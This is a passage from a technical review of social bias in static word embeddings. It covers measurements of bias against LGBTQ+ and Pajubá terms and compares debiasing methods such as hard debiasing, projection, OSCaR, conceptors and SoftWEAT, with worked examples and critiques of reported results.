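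Adjectives close to "man" included "good" and "great", while those close to "transwoman" included "unkind" and "arrogant". This may reflect real hostility in the text, but the choice of word probably exaggerates it. The usual spelling is "trans woman", and many trans people object to the single word, so the vector for "transwoman" is learned from an unrepresentative sample of writing. Word frequency may also contribute, because "good" is common, like "man", and "unkind" is rare, like "transwoman".

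The same researchers tried to find one direction for all genders. They ran PCA on 12 binary words, on 12 non-binary pronouns and on both lists together, then compared the leading components by cosine distance. The combined component was 1.48 from the binary one and 1.93 from the non-binary one, so they concluded that it mainly reflected binary gender.

That conclusion appears to be backwards. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so a distance close to 2 means that two components lie on nearly the same line but point in opposite directions. Reversing the signs gives cosines of 0.48 and 0.93, or angles of about 61 and 22 degrees, so the combined component is much closer to the non-binary one. Dev and colleagues also suspected that it reflected word frequency more than gender. The corrected angles support this, because the non-binary list mixes extremely common words, "they" and "them",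 with words that hardly occur, such as "xir" and "zem".

### Pajubá in Portuguese embeddings

Pajubá is a dialect that LGBTQIAP+ communities in Brazil, especially trans women, developed partly to talk safely among themselves. Speakers give everyday words hidden meanings. For example, the woman's name "Kátia" stands for alcoholic drinks. In *Polarizations in Static Word Embeddings*, Ferro Junior, Ribeiro and Rocha (2026) took 564 single words from a Pajubá dictionary and looked them up in four Portuguese embeddings (word2vec, GloVe, fastText and Wang2Vec). They measured bias but did not try to remove it.

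About 74% of the terms had vectors, but this overstates how well the embeddings represent the Pajubá dialect. Most of the terms found were standard Portuguese words, and the vector for "Kátia" presumably represents the name rather than the Pajubá meaning, a drink. The missing terms included common words such as "aqué" (money).

To measure tone, the researchers drew an axis between the averages of 25 negative and 25 positive words and projected dialect terms onto it. They chose only terms that speakers use neutrally. "Viado", for instance, is an insult for gay men elsewhere but an ordinary form of address among Pajubá speakers. For 48 terms for people, 81% of the projections were negative, compared with 72% for 40 terms for objects.

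The small difference between these figures weakens the case for a bias against identities in particular. Many object terms are sexual or anatomical, which could explain their negative scores, but the study doesn't include ordinary Portuguese nouns for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the 81% reflects prejudice and how much reflects where the axis places most words.

"Trans" was an apparent exception, scoring positive in all four embeddings while "transexual" and "transgênero" were strongly negative. Ferro Junior and colleagues attribute this to the use of "trans" as a prefix in many unrelated Portuguese words, another example of the problem of multiple senses.

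They also wanted to run WEAT but found no natural counterpart for such a wide range of identities. They used a version for a single group of words instead, which compares each word's similarity to pleasant and unpleasant words. These are the effect sizes for standard Portuguese identity terms, with negative values on the unpleasant side:

| Embedding | Gender terms | p | Orientation terms | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
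| word2vec | −0.50 | 0.64 | −0.36 | 0.81 |
| GloVe | −0.95 | 0.30 | −0.18 | 0.87 |
| fastText | +0.20 | 0.86 | +0.73 | 0.74 |
| Wang2Vec | −1.32 | 0.20 | −0.39 | 0.84 |

Six of the eight values are negative, which is consistent with a negative tendency but does not establish one, because none is close to statistical significance. This is partly because the word lists are small. Still, the eight gender terms could have given a significant result if all of them had vectors and leaned clearly negative, since only 2 of the 256 possible arrangements of signs would be as extreme.

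The clearest findings are qualitative. In three of the four embeddings, the adjectives nearest to "travesti", a neutral term for trans women in Pajubá, included words for criminals. Ferro Junior and colleagues suggest that news reports of violence against trans people may be responsible, in which case the embeddings associate victims of crime with words for criminals.

### Who chooses the words

Queer people are well placed to spot problems such as the spelling "transwoman", but researchers seldom ask them. Weber and colleagues reviewed 86 papers from the main archive of language-technology research and found that very few involved queer people in developing or evaluating their methods. Only 3 of the 15 papers on hate speech and toxicity did so, even though detection systems often flag reclaimed slurs as abuse.

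Weber and colleagues also criticise the fixed lists of identities used in all the papers that specifically study queerness. Terms change in tone, as "transvestite" did when it went from a clinical word to an often offensive one, and some people refuse to be classified at all. The researchers argue that the communities concerned would have to keep rewriting any representation of queerness. This is a serious problem for projection, because people may keep using debiased embeddings for years after the word list is out of date. Consulting these communities would improve the choice of words, but "cisgender" would still be uncommon and "xe" would still lack a usable vector.

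### Tests of projection

There is very little evidence on whether projection works for LGBTQ+ terms in static embeddings. Researchers have mostly measured the bias. Elsafoury (2023), in *Thesis Distillation*, reports that all 15 static embeddings examined link swear words to inoffensive terms for marginalised groups, including LGBTQ people. Papakyriakopoulos, Hegelich and colleagues (2020), in *Bias in word embeddings*, compared "straight" and "gay" in German embeddings. They also covered mitigation, both in the embeddings and in the algorithms that use them. Ferro Junior and colleagues report that terms related to homosexuality lay near concepts of violence, prohibition and abuse.

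The most direct evidence on removal comes from Cafferata and Beiró's experiment with first names, which included a score comparing heteronormative and queer terms. Hard debiasing for gender left that score almost unchanged, as expected if the male–female direction does not capture this kind of bias. The names method lowered it by only about a fifth, also unsurprising because names indicate so little about orientation. Neither method used a defining set for LGBTQ+ groups, so these results do not show how much bias a well-chosen set could remove.

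Other recent projection studies leave out sexual orientation and gender identity. Kocadag and colleagues used identity terms for gender and race only. Omrani and colleagues tested gender, race and age in 2022, but could apply hard debiasing only to gender because they lacked suitable word sets for the other two. Their later paper, *Social-Group-Agnostic Bias Mitigation via the Stereotype Content Model* (Omrani, Salkhordeh Ziabari and colleagues, 2023), proposes a method for "understudied and/or unmarked social groups" that replaces group words with pairs for warmth and competence, such as "genuine" and "fake". The method would avoid most of the problems with LGBTQ+ labels, but the reported gains for gender, race and age do not show that it works for sexual orientation or gender identity.

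## Ways to remove a bias subspace

A word list fixes the bias subspace, but there are several ways to take that subspace out of the vectors. They differ in which words they change and in what they do to words such as "grandmother", which are gendered by definition. Three invented unit vectors help to compare them:

| Word | Gender | Caring | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| grandmother | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
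| grandfather | −0.6 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

The third coordinate stands for the use of "grandfather" as a legal verb, and the bias direction g is (1, 0, 0). "Nurse" has a cosine of 0.96 with "grandmother" and 0.02 with "grandfather".

### Hard debiasing

Hard debiasing, the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, has two steps. Neutralising takes every word on a list of neutral words, removes its component in the bias subspace B and restores unit length:

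w′ = (w − w_B) / |w − w_B|

Here w_B is the part of w that lies inside B. The vector for "nurse" becomes (0, 1, 0), and its cosine is 0.6 with "grandmother" and 0.48 with "grandfather". The cosines still differ because the vector for "grandfather" has a law component.

Equalising closes the gap. For a set of words with mean μ, let ν = μ − μ_B be the part of the mean outside B. Each word e in the set becomes

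e′ = ν + √(1 − |ν|²) · (e_B − μ_B) / |e_B − μ_B|

The square root restores unit length. In the example, ν is (0, 0.54, 0.32), so "grandmother" becomes (0.78, 0.54, 0.32) and "grandfather" becomes (−0.78, 0.54, 0.32). Both have a cosine of 0.54 with "nurse". The two words also have equal cosines with any other neutral word, because a neutral word has no component in B and the equalised words differ only in B.

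Subtracting μ_B matters because both words in a pair can lie on the same side of zero. In the Google News vectors, "male" and "female" both lay on the female side. Without the subtraction, rescaling would have made their vectors identical.

A drawback of equalising is that it can remove useful differences in meaning. In the example, it gives "grandmother" half of the legal sense of "grandfather" and leaves "grandfather" with the other half. Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge that a language model should give "to grandfather a regulation" a higher probability than "to grandmother a regulation", and that equalising removes this distinction.

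Someone also has to decide which words are neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues treated every word as neutral unless it was on a list of gendered words that they compiled partly automatically. The guide to WEFE prints a long list from the same project. Its odd entries, such as "chocolate eclair", "overnight delivery" and "minivehicle joint venture", probably do little harm. The inclusion of "ballerina", "gynecologist" and "socialite" is a bigger problem, because words on the list are not neutralised. "Socialite" therefore keeps its entire gender component, although it was the fifth most female of all the occupations that Bolukbasi and colleagues tested.

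Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 analogies to be stereotyped before hard debiasing and 6% after it. The query "He is to doctor as she is to what?" then returned "physician" instead of "nurse". Bolukbasi and colleagues also report that the method preserved appropriate analogies, such as the one between "ovarian cancer" and "prostate cancer". But this pair is on the project's list of pairs to equalise, and equalising makes the difference within each pair exactly parallel to g, so the method was almost certain to preserve the analogy.

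### The missing lists for race, religion and age

Gender has unusually many ready-made word pairs. The WEFE guide lists 52 for equalising, though some are doubtful. Equalising "prostate cancer" and "ovarian cancer" erases every difference between them except gender, so both become equally close to a neutral word such as "bladder". Equalising "fella" and "granny" gives "fella", a word for a man of any age, part of the meaning of a word for an old woman.

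Other categories also need a list of words to exempt and a list of sets to equalise, but they often have neither. Sets to equalise are especially hard to find because first names and many religious words have no counterparts in other groups.

The WEFE guide's example for ethnicity specifies no words to exempt from neutralising, so the program neutralises even "african" and "asian". For equalising, the example uses lists of stereotypes instead of names for groups. One list contains "doctor", "engineer", "laborer" and "teacher", and another contains "slave", "musician", "runner", "criminal" and "homeless". Equalising these lists would make the vectors for "doctor" and "laborer" identical outside the ethnicity subspace. If neutralising comes first, as in the original procedure, their components inside the subspace are already zero, so the equalising formula divides zero by zero and rounding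 errors determine where the words end up. The guide gives no evidence that the procedure reduced ethnic bias, because its last lines of code print the scores from an earlier gender test.

### Soft debiasing

Soft debiasing, also from Bolukbasi and colleagues, multiplies every word vector by one matrix T. The method chooses T to minimise

|(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW|² + λ |(TN)ᵀ(TB)|²

The columns of W are the vectors of all words, the columns of N are the vectors of the neutral words, and the columns of B are the bias directions. The squared norm is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The first term measures how much the dot products between words change, and the second measures how much the neutral words still overlap with the bias subspace. λ sets the balance between the two terms. A very large λ removes the bias component from the neutral words completely, and λ = 0 changes nothing. Bolukbasi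 and colleagues used λ = 0.2.

The solution is simple if the words' bias components are unrelated to their other coordinates. T then multiplies every bias component by

√( a² / (a² + λn) )

where a is the sum of the squared bias components over the whole vocabulary and n is the same sum over the neutral words. With λ = 0.2 and a = n = 1, the factor is 0.91. With a = n = 100, it is 0.999, so almost nothing changes. The first term of the objective covers every pair of words and the second covers only single words, so the same λ has less effect in a larger vocabulary.

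This may be why soft debiasing removed fewer stereotyped analogies than hard debiasing. But Manzini and colleagues measured large effects of soft debiasing on their Reddit vectors, so implementations probably differ in how they scale the two terms. Both methods barely changed scores on the standard benchmarks. A word-similarity score fell from 54.5 to 54.1 with hard debiasing and to 54.2 with soft debiasing.

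### Subtraction and linear projection

Dev and Phillips objected that hard debiasing is not fully automatic, because people have to sort some of the words first. They tested operations that need little more than the bias direction. The simplest is subtraction, which takes the same vector from every word:

w′ = w − g

The difference between any two words w and v stays the same:

w′ − v′ = (w − g) − (v − g) = w − v

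Subtracting g moves every word by the same amount in the same direction, so the distances between words don't change. The cosines do change, because they depend on where the words lie relative to the origin. In the example, "nurse" moves to (−0.4, 0.8, 0), and the gap between its cosines with "grandmother" and "grandfather" shrinks from 0.94 to 0.35. But "grandfather" moves further out on the male side, from −0.6 to −1.6. Since the sign of g is arbitrary, adding g would be just as justified. Dev and Phillips included subtraction only as a baseline.

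Linear projection removes from each word its own component along g. For a subspace with several directions g₁ to gₖ, the formula becomes

w′ = w − Σ (w·gᵢ) gᵢ

as *FairLangProc* (2025), a Python package for fairness in language processing, gives it. The directions must be unit vectors at right angles to each other, which PCA guarantees. *Null it out* repeats the projection with new directions from trained classifiers. Kresin and colleagues found that the associations WEAT measures are spread over many components, so removing one direction is unlikely to eliminate them.

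Linear projection removes the bias component from every word, including words that define the category. In the example, "nurse" becomes (0, 0.8, 0) and "grandmother" becomes (0, 0.6, 0), so the two point the same way and "grandmother" is no longer female. In a real embedding, "he" and "she" should end up almost identical, while "man" and "woman" should stay somewhat apart because "man" has more senses. This loss is a problem for any program that needs to know that a grandmother is a woman, although Dev and Phillips suggest that it may be harmless because projection removes only the association the user wanted to avoid.

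### Partial projection

Partial projection tries to spare such words without a list. It splits each word vector into its bias component β and the remainder r, which has length η. It then multiplies the bias component by a damping function f of that length:

w′ = r + f(η) β g

This leaves out a constant that is the same for every word. If f is 0, the result is linear projection, and if f is 1, the word does not change. Dev and Phillips tried three functions, given here with their scale parameter σ set to 1:

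- f₁(η) = 1 / (η + 1)²
- f₂(η) = exp(−η²)
- f₃(η) = 1 / (2η)

All three functions fall as η grows. A word such as "she", whose vector should consist largely of gender, therefore keeps more of its bias component than a word with a lot of meaning besides gender. In the example, f₁ keeps 39% of the component for "grandmother" and 31% for "nurse", a small difference for two words that need opposite treatment. The third function enlarges the component when η is below 0.5.

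Dev and Phillips's explanation contradicts these formulas. They say they want to protect words far from the bias axis, but their functions remove the most from those words. They also say that a larger σ removes bias from more words, but in all three formulas it removes less. The formulas are better suited than the explanation to keeping the component for defining words, though they do so imperfectly, as "grandmother" shows.

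Damping also depends on the length of the vectors. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (Dev, 2020) lists the lengths of eight GloVe vectors, which range from 4.1 for "haymaker" to 9.7 for "talk". At these lengths, f₁ keeps between 1% and 4% of the bias component, so partial projection is almost the same as linear projection. *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding* lets the user directly set the degree of debiasing for each group of words.

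Dev tested the operations for gender on GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia. Higher is better in every row except WEAT, where 0 is best, and the last column uses f₁:

| Measure | Original | Hard | Subtraction | Linear | Partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECT, using gender pairs | 0.798 | 0.917 | 0.963 | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| EQT | 0.128 | 0.145 | 0.268 | 0.283 | 0.280 |
| WEAT | 1.623 | 1.221 | 1.427 | 1.233 | 1.253 |
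| WordSim | 0.637 | 0.537 | 0.627 | 0.627 | 0.628 |
| SimLex | 0.324 | 0.314 | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.324 |
| Google analogies | 0.623 | 0.561 | 0.538 | 0.565 | 0.571 |

Partial projection preserved only very slightly more meaning than linear projection. Dev and Phillips also conclude that linear projection removes bias better than hard debiasing. The table supports this less than it seems to, because EQT favours linear projection. Once "man" and "woman" nearly coincide, "man is to woman as doctor is to what?" becomes a search for the nearest neighbour of "doctor", which is often a synonym or plural. Hard debiasing keeps the two words apart, so it doesn't have this advantage. Hard debiasing scored slightly better than linear projection on WEAT, and also on the version of ECT that uses first names (0.968 compared with 0.935).

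The test may also have used a faulty version of hard debiasing. Dev and Phillips print a formula in which ν is the difference between the average of all the sets and the mean of the set in question, which would put the equalised words in the wrong places. The WordSim score fell by 0.1 in their test, but Bolukbasi and colleagues found almost no loss on the same benchmark.

### OSCaR

Projection can also remove associations that a program needs. Dev, Li and colleagues (2021) showed this in *OSCAR* with natural language inference, the task of classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A model using GloVe vectors gave a 97% probability that "A woman sold a watch" follows from "A matriarch sold a watch", but only 16% after projection.

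Their alternative, OSCaR (orthogonal subspace correction and rectification), does not delete a direction. It takes two concepts that ought to be independent, such as occupation and gender, and rotates the vectors to bring the two directions to a right angle. The steps are:

1. Find a unit direction for each concept, v₁ and v₂, and the angle θ′ between them.
2. Split each word vector into a part in the plane of v₁ and v₂ and a part outside it, which stays as it is.
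3. Rotate the part in the plane by an angle that depends on its position. A vector along v₁ does not move, and a vector along v₂ turns by θ = 90° − θ′.
4. Put the two parts back together.

A word between the two directions, at an angle φ from v₁, turns by

θφ / θ′

Past v₂, the rotation becomes gradually smaller until it reaches zero at −v₁:

θ(180° − φ) / (180° − θ′)

Two similar formulas cover the other half of the plane. If the directions are 60° apart, for example, v₂ turns by 30°, and a word vector halfway between them turns by 15°. The rotation doesn't change the length of any word vector.

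In the experiments, Dev and colleagues kept the occupation direction fixed and moved the gender direction, represented by "he" and "she". The occupation direction was the first principal component of ten words, including "scientist", "maid" and "banker". Whether it represents occupation in general depends on whether the word vectors were centered first. Without centering, the component mostly reflects what the ten words have in common, while with centering it reflects how they differ, which could include status or even gender.

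In the three-word example, suppose that "nurse" lies exactly along the occupation direction. It does not move, and its cosine falls from 0.96 to 0.89 with "grandmother" and rises from 0.02 to 0.35 with "grandfather". The cosine between the occupation direction and the difference between "grandmother" and "grandfather" falls from 0.61 to 0.38. It does not reach zero because each word turns by a different amount. *VERB* (2021), which describes a tool for visualising these methods, also notes that OSCaR makes the two concepts orthogonal as a whole but can leave associations between individual words.

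Dev and colleagues compared OSCaR with three other methods on GloVe vectors. WEAT* is their version of WEAT for associations that debiasing should preserve, such as the one between "brother" and "gentleman", so high scores are good. The percentages are the share of sentence pairs that the inference model classified correctly. The neutral pairs link an occupation to a man or a woman, and the other pairs test real knowledge of gender.

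| Measure | Original | Linear | Hard | Repeated projection | OSCaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT, occupations | 1.768 | 0.618 | 0.241 | 0.495 | 0.235 |
| WEAT, work and home | 0.535 | 0.168 | 0.157 | 0.117 | 0.170 |
| WEAT, maths and arts | 0.788 | 0.282 | 0.273 | 0.192 | 0.307 |
| Neutral pairs | 29.6% | 39.7% | 32.7% | 53.9% | 41.4% |
| WEAT*, gendered words | 1.856 | 1.207 | 1.554 | 1.368 | 1.396 |
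| WEAT*, first names | 1.874 | 1.389 | 0.822 | 0.873 | 1.543 |
| Entailments | 96.7% | 86.5% | 89.1% | 79.3% | 91.1% |
| Contradictions | 88.8% | 71.3% | 75.2% | 63.4% | 75.9% |

OSCaR removed about as much bias as linear projection and kept more gender information on all four measures of retention. It was clearly better at removing bias only on the occupation test, which measures the association it corrects. Its occupation direction came from different words than those in the test, so the improvement was not simply due to reusing the same list. It did no better on the tests for work and home or for maths and arts.

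OSCaR still loses some meaning, as the model recognised 13 percentage points fewer contradictions with its vectors than with the original ones. Repeated projection made the model most neutral about occupations but did worst on entailments and contradictions, so some trade-off between reducing bias and keeping meaning seems hard to avoid. Hard debiasing preserved ordinary gendered words best, because it exempts or equalises many of them, but did worst on first names. Dev and colleagues allowed the word lists for hard debiasing and repeated projection to overlap with some test words, which may have favoured those two methods.

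### Inputs and numbers of groups

This table shows the cosine of "nurse" with each of the other two words in the example. The soft debiasing cosines are calculated with a T that halves the gender component, and the partial projection cosines with f₁.

| Operation | "Grandmother" | "Grandfather" | Inputs besides the bias subspace | More than two groups? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.02 | | |
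| Hard debiasing | 0.54 | 0.54 | Neutral or exempt words, and sets to equalise | Yes, if each set has a word for every group |
| Soft debiasing | 0.97 | 0.40 | Neutral words and λ | Yes |
| Subtraction | 0.99 | 0.64 | None | No, it uses a single vector |
| Linear projection | 1.00 | 0.60 | None | Yes |
| Partial projection | 0.97 | 0.52 | A damping function, σ and the mean of the defining sets | In principle, with distance from the subspace as η |
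| OSCaR | 0.89 | 0.35 | Words for a second concept | Not in the version tested |

Only hard debiasing makes "nurse" equally similar to both words in a gendered pair, but it needs the most word lists. For race and age, where those lists are poor, linear projection is the most practical choice if the loss of group meaning is acceptable.

OSCaR needs no list of exempt words, but someone has to name each unwanted association in advance. Correcting the association between gender and occupation does not directly correct the one between gender and intelligence. Dev and colleagues suggest using OSCaR for age and ability or for religion and virtue, but they tested it only on gender. OSCaR also represents each concept by one direction, which is not enough to represent three religions. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vectorized Language Representations with Iterative Orthogonalization* (Aboagye, Zheng and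 colleagues, 2023) presents a successor that makes the concepts fully orthogonal and extends to more than two subspaces.

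## Removing several categories from one embedding

A company that uses one embedding throughout its software may want to remove gender, race and religion bias from it together. If it projects out each category in turn, a later projection can partly undo an earlier one when the categories' bias directions are not at right angles.

### When bias directions overlap

Let a = (1, 0, 0) be the gender direction, b = (0.6, 0.8, 0) the race direction and w = (0.5, 0.5, 0.707) the vector of some word. The cosine between the two directions is 0.6, and w has a component of 0.5 along a and 0.7 along b.

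Removing a leaves (0, 0.5, 0.707), which has a component of 0.4 along b. Removing b then subtracts 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.24, 0.32, 0) and leaves (−0.24, 0.18, 0.707). The race component is now zero, but the gender component, which was zero after the first step, is now −0.24, about half its original size and with the opposite sign.

| Removal | Resulting vector | Gender component | Race component |
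|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.5, 0.5, 0.707) | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Gender, then race | (−0.24, 0.18, 0.707) | −0.24 | 0 |
| Race, then gender | (0, −0.06, 0.707) | 0 | −0.05 |
| Both together | (0, 0, 0.707) | 0 | 0 |

If c is the cosine between the directions, removing a and then b leaves this component along a:

−c [w·b − c (w·a)]

Unless the two directions coincide, this is zero for every word only when c is 0. Removing both categories can also give a word a bias it didn't have. The vector (0, 1, 0) has no gender component, but removing gender and then race gives it one of −0.48. Repeating both removals shrinks the leftover gender component, since each further round multiplies it by c², here 0.36.

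To remove both categories together, a program first makes their directions perpendicular. It subtracts from b its component along a, which leaves (0, 0.8, 0), and scales the result to (0, 1, 0). It then removes the word vector's components along a and this new direction. Subtracting the components along the original a and b in a single step would count their overlap twice and leave (−0.42, −0.06, 0.707), which is worse than removing them one after the other in either order.

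The effect of a leftover gender component depends on whether debiasing has kept group words such as "he" and "she" distinct. If linear projection has made them identical, the leftover component brings a word no closer to one than to the other. Hard debiasing keeps them distinct, so the leftover component makes a word's association with men differ from its association with women.

### Recomputing the second direction

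The problem above arises when the program computes both directions from the original vectors. If it instead removes a from every word and then recomputes b, the words in the race pairs no longer differ along a. With a single race pair, the new b is (0, 1, 0), and removing it gives the same result as joint removal, (0, 0, 0.707). Removing race first and then recomputing the gender direction also gives this result.

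Order can still matter because hard debiasing exempts some words from the first removal. If any of those words also appear in the second category's defining sets, the second direction can include part of the first. This could easily happen with first names, which indicate both gender and race.

Principal component analysis can also pick a different direction after the first removal. Suppose the half-vectors of two race pairs are ±(3, 1, 0) and ±(0, 0, 2). The leading component lies along (3, 1, 0), because that pair is further apart. Removing gender, (1, 0, 0), shrinks the first pair to ±(0, 1, 0), so the leading component becomes (0, 0, 1). Starting with gender therefore removes the first and third coordinates from the embedding, while starting with race removes the first and second. Removing every component of each category would avoid this dependence on order, but would also remove more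 meaning.

### Experiments on order

Cheng, Ge and Liu (2022), in *Toward Understanding Bias Correlations for Mitigation in NLP*, tested hard debiasing for gender, race and religion on Reddit vectors like those of Manzini and colleagues, with two components per category. These are the MAC scores for each category:

| Category measured | Original | Removed alone | Removed second | Removed third | All three removed jointly |
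|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.623 | 0.695 | 0.654 | 0.655 | 0.794 |
| Race | 0.892 | 0.925 | 0.889 to 0.892 | 0.891 | 0.880 |
| Religion | 0.859 | 0.937 | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.930 |

Removing a category second or third worked much less well than removing it alone, and removing race this way had no benefit. Removing categories jointly worked better for gender and religion. The analogies followed the same pattern. After removing religion and then gender, "man is to chairman as woman is to" still gave "secretary", while the top five analogies after joint removal had the same occupation on both sides.

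Cheng, Ge and Liu attribute this to overlap between the bias subspaces, but their evidence for overlap is weak. They reduced the subspaces to three dimensions, drew them as planes and observed that the planes intersect. Any two planes through the origin of a three-dimensional space share at least a line, but in the original embedding two planes usually meet only at the origin.

The scores do not fit the explanation well either. Gender scored 0.654 whether race or religion was removed first, and religion scored 0.865 whether gender or race was removed first. Different pairs of categories should overlap by different amounts, so something else about running the program twice may be responsible.

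The gains from joint removal are also hard to interpret. The paper stacks the directions of all three categories, but its formula subtracts each component separately, which is correct only for perpendicular directions, and the paper does not mention making them perpendicular. Removing the gender subspace already sets a neutral word's gender component to zero, so the further rise in MAC from 0.695 to 0.794 must come from some other change. MAC rises with any increase in the average distance between group words and stereotypes, including an increase caused by subtracting too much.

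In *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry*, Cheng and colleagues tried a different joint method, JoSEC, on the same text. It looks for the one unit vector u that lies closest to all the subspaces, by maximising

Σ (u·v)², summed over the components v of every category

and removes only that direction. The MAC scores for the three categories added up to 2.374 originally and 2.534 after JoSEC. Removing religion, race and gender in that order gave 2.481, and starting with race gave 2.451. In both sequences the first category did best. Religion scored 0.937 when it came first and 0.868 when it came second.

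A single direction seems insufficient for removing three categories of bias. If the gender and race directions are perpendicular, every direction in their plane fits the pair equally well, so the choice is arbitrary. If u lies halfway between them, a word with components of 0.5 along one and −0.5 along the other has no component along u and keeps both biases. The earlier method of stacking all the directions reached a total of 2.604 on the same kind of vectors, but the JoSEC experiment did not include it.

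Cheng and colleagues also included two simpler alternatives, which added or averaged the subspaces. These totalled 2.368 and 2.391, and the researchers took the poor results as evidence that biases are related nonlinearly. But a sum and an average point in the same direction, so they would have scored the same if scaled to unit length. The different scores suggest that the program removed the wrong amount. The sign of each component is also arbitrary, so adding components from different categories can give unrelated results depending on which signs they have.

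An Utrecht master's thesis tested order with another method. Zhang (2022), in *Study on Iterative Nullspace Projection Debiasing of Multiple Attributes of Word Embeddings*, removed gender, with two groups, and race, with three. The method was the classifier-based repeated projection of *Null it out*. The thesis compared four strategies:

- gender first, then race
- race first, then gender
- both together, with each gender and each race as a separate group
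- both together, with each combination of gender and race as a group

*Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases* (2021) calls the two joint strategies independent grouping, which here involves five groups, and intersectional grouping, which involves six. Zhang judged the results by classifier accuracy, WEAT and performance on an application. The two sequences gave very good or very poor results depending on which category came first, while the joint strategies gave moderate ones. A cautious user might therefore prefer joint removal, because nobody knows in advance which sequence will work best.

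### Conceptors

Joint removal by projection deletes every chosen direction completely. Karve, Ungar and Sedoc (2019), in *Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT*, instead shrink directions by different amounts. Take a list of n group words whose vectors are the columns of a matrix Z, and let R = ZZᵀ/n. The conceptor for the list is

C = R (R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and α is a setting that controls how strong the effect is. C acts as a soft projection onto the directions in which the group words have large components. Debiasing applies its opposite, NOT C = I − C. If R has a strength of r along some direction, NOT C multiplies every word's component along it by

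1 / (1 + α²r)

With r = 0.05, this keeps 83% of the component when α = 2 and 17% when α = 10.

Conceptors for different lists combine by operations that behave like logic:

- C AND B = (C⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹
- C OR B = NOT (NOT C AND NOT B)

Substituting the formula for C into these definitions gives the debiasing matrix for two lists:

NOT (C OR B) = [I + α² (R₁ + R₂)]⁻¹

The order of the lists doesn't matter here, because R₁ + R₂ equals R₂ + R₁. Each R is an average over its own list, so a short list of pronouns counts as much as a long list of names. A direction that appears in both lists shrinks more than it would with either list alone, but less than if the two conceptors were applied one after the other.

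Karve and colleagues present this as a way to remove race and gender together, but their experiments treat the two separately. They used OR to combine three gender lists, consisting of pronouns and kinship terms, a longer list of gendered words, and first names. These are the WEAT effect sizes for gender with career and family words:

| Embedding | Original | Hard debiasing | Conceptor from one pooled list | Three conceptors joined by OR |
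|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 1.78 | 1.20 | 0.35 | −0.51 |
| word2vec | 1.81 | 1.56 | 1.40 | 0.84 |
| fastText | 1.67 | 1.14 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

The researchers conclude that OR generally works better than pooling the lists, but in GloVe it reversed the bias. Across these tests and those for maths and science, OR came closer to zero than pooling in five of nine comparisons, was further away in three and tied in one. For race, conceptors reduced the effect size in GloVe from 1.35 to 0.69, but in word2vec they moved it further from zero, from −0.27 to −0.55.

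A conceptor also removes more than the difference between groups, because it is computed from the group words' own vectors rather than their differences. If "he" is (−1, 1) and "she" is (1, 1), then R is the identity matrix, so the conceptor shrinks the second coordinate, which the two pronouns share, as much as the first, which represents gender. This probably explains why conceptors did so well on MAC in the comparison by Schlender and Spanakis, since shrinking whatever all religious words share moves every religion away from the stereotypes.

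It may also explain why conceptors can improve an embedding. Using all the gender words as the list raised GloVe's score from 40.76 to 45.85 on SimLex and from 28.42 to 34.51 on SimVerb, a benchmark of verbs, but lowered it from 76.03 to 70.92 on RG65, a benchmark of 65 noun pairs. The gains may have little to do with gender, since Karve and colleagues mention earlier work that applied the same operation to a whole vocabulary just to improve the vectors.

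### HardWEAT and SoftWEAT

Popović and colleagues designed two joint methods around the WEAT score. They tested both on gender, race and religion (Islam, Christianity and atheism) in GloVe, fastText and word2vec.

HardWEAT works as follows:

1. Find one bias direction for each category by principal component analysis.
2. Give each category a bias level, which is the average of its WEAT effect sizes.
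3. Average the directions, with more weight for categories with higher bias levels, and remove this one average direction from all neutral words.
4. For each category, place the centres of its groups at equal intervals around a small circle.
5. Place the words of each group at equal intervals around a much larger circle centred on the group's point.

Step 3 has the same weakness as JoSEC, because removing one average direction can leave most of each category in place. Popović and colleagues acknowledge that it works poorly when many categories have similar bias levels and widely separated directions. Steps 4 and 5 discard the group words' original vectors almost entirely. A word's new position depends on its place in the list and on circle sizes that the program partly chooses at random.

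HardWEAT reduced the bias level to 0.0 for every category in every embedding, but the procedure guarantees this. It spaces each group's words evenly around a circle, so their average vector is the circle's centre. These centres lie very close together, while the words within each group are far apart, so the WEAT effect size divides a tiny difference by a large spread. If the small and large circles have radii of 0.01 and 1, for example, the effect size can be no more than about 0.03 whatever the attribute words are, even for "he" and "she" with "beard" and "pregnant".

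SoftWEAT moves groups of words without scattering them:

1. For each group, pick the attribute sets to which it is too close, by default those in tests with an effect size above 0.6 in either direction.
2. Find vectors at right angles to the main direction of each of these sets, and choose the one, n, that lowers the WEAT scores most.
3. Add the nearest common neighbours of each group word to the list, for example the 20 nearest.
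4. Shift every word on the extended list by λ(n − m), where m is the average vector of the group words and λ is between 0 and 1.

All the words on the list move by the same amount, so their positions relative to each other stay the same, and the rest of the vocabulary does not move. These are the bias levels after debiasing, where 0 is best:

| Embedding and category | SoftWEAT, λ = 0.4 | SoftWEAT, λ = 0.6 | SoftWEAT, λ = 1 | Conceptors joined by OR |
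|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, gender | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| GloVe, race | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| GloVe, religion | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| fastText, gender | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| fastText, race | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| fastText, religion | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| word2vec, gender | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| word2vec, race | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
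| word2vec, religion | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

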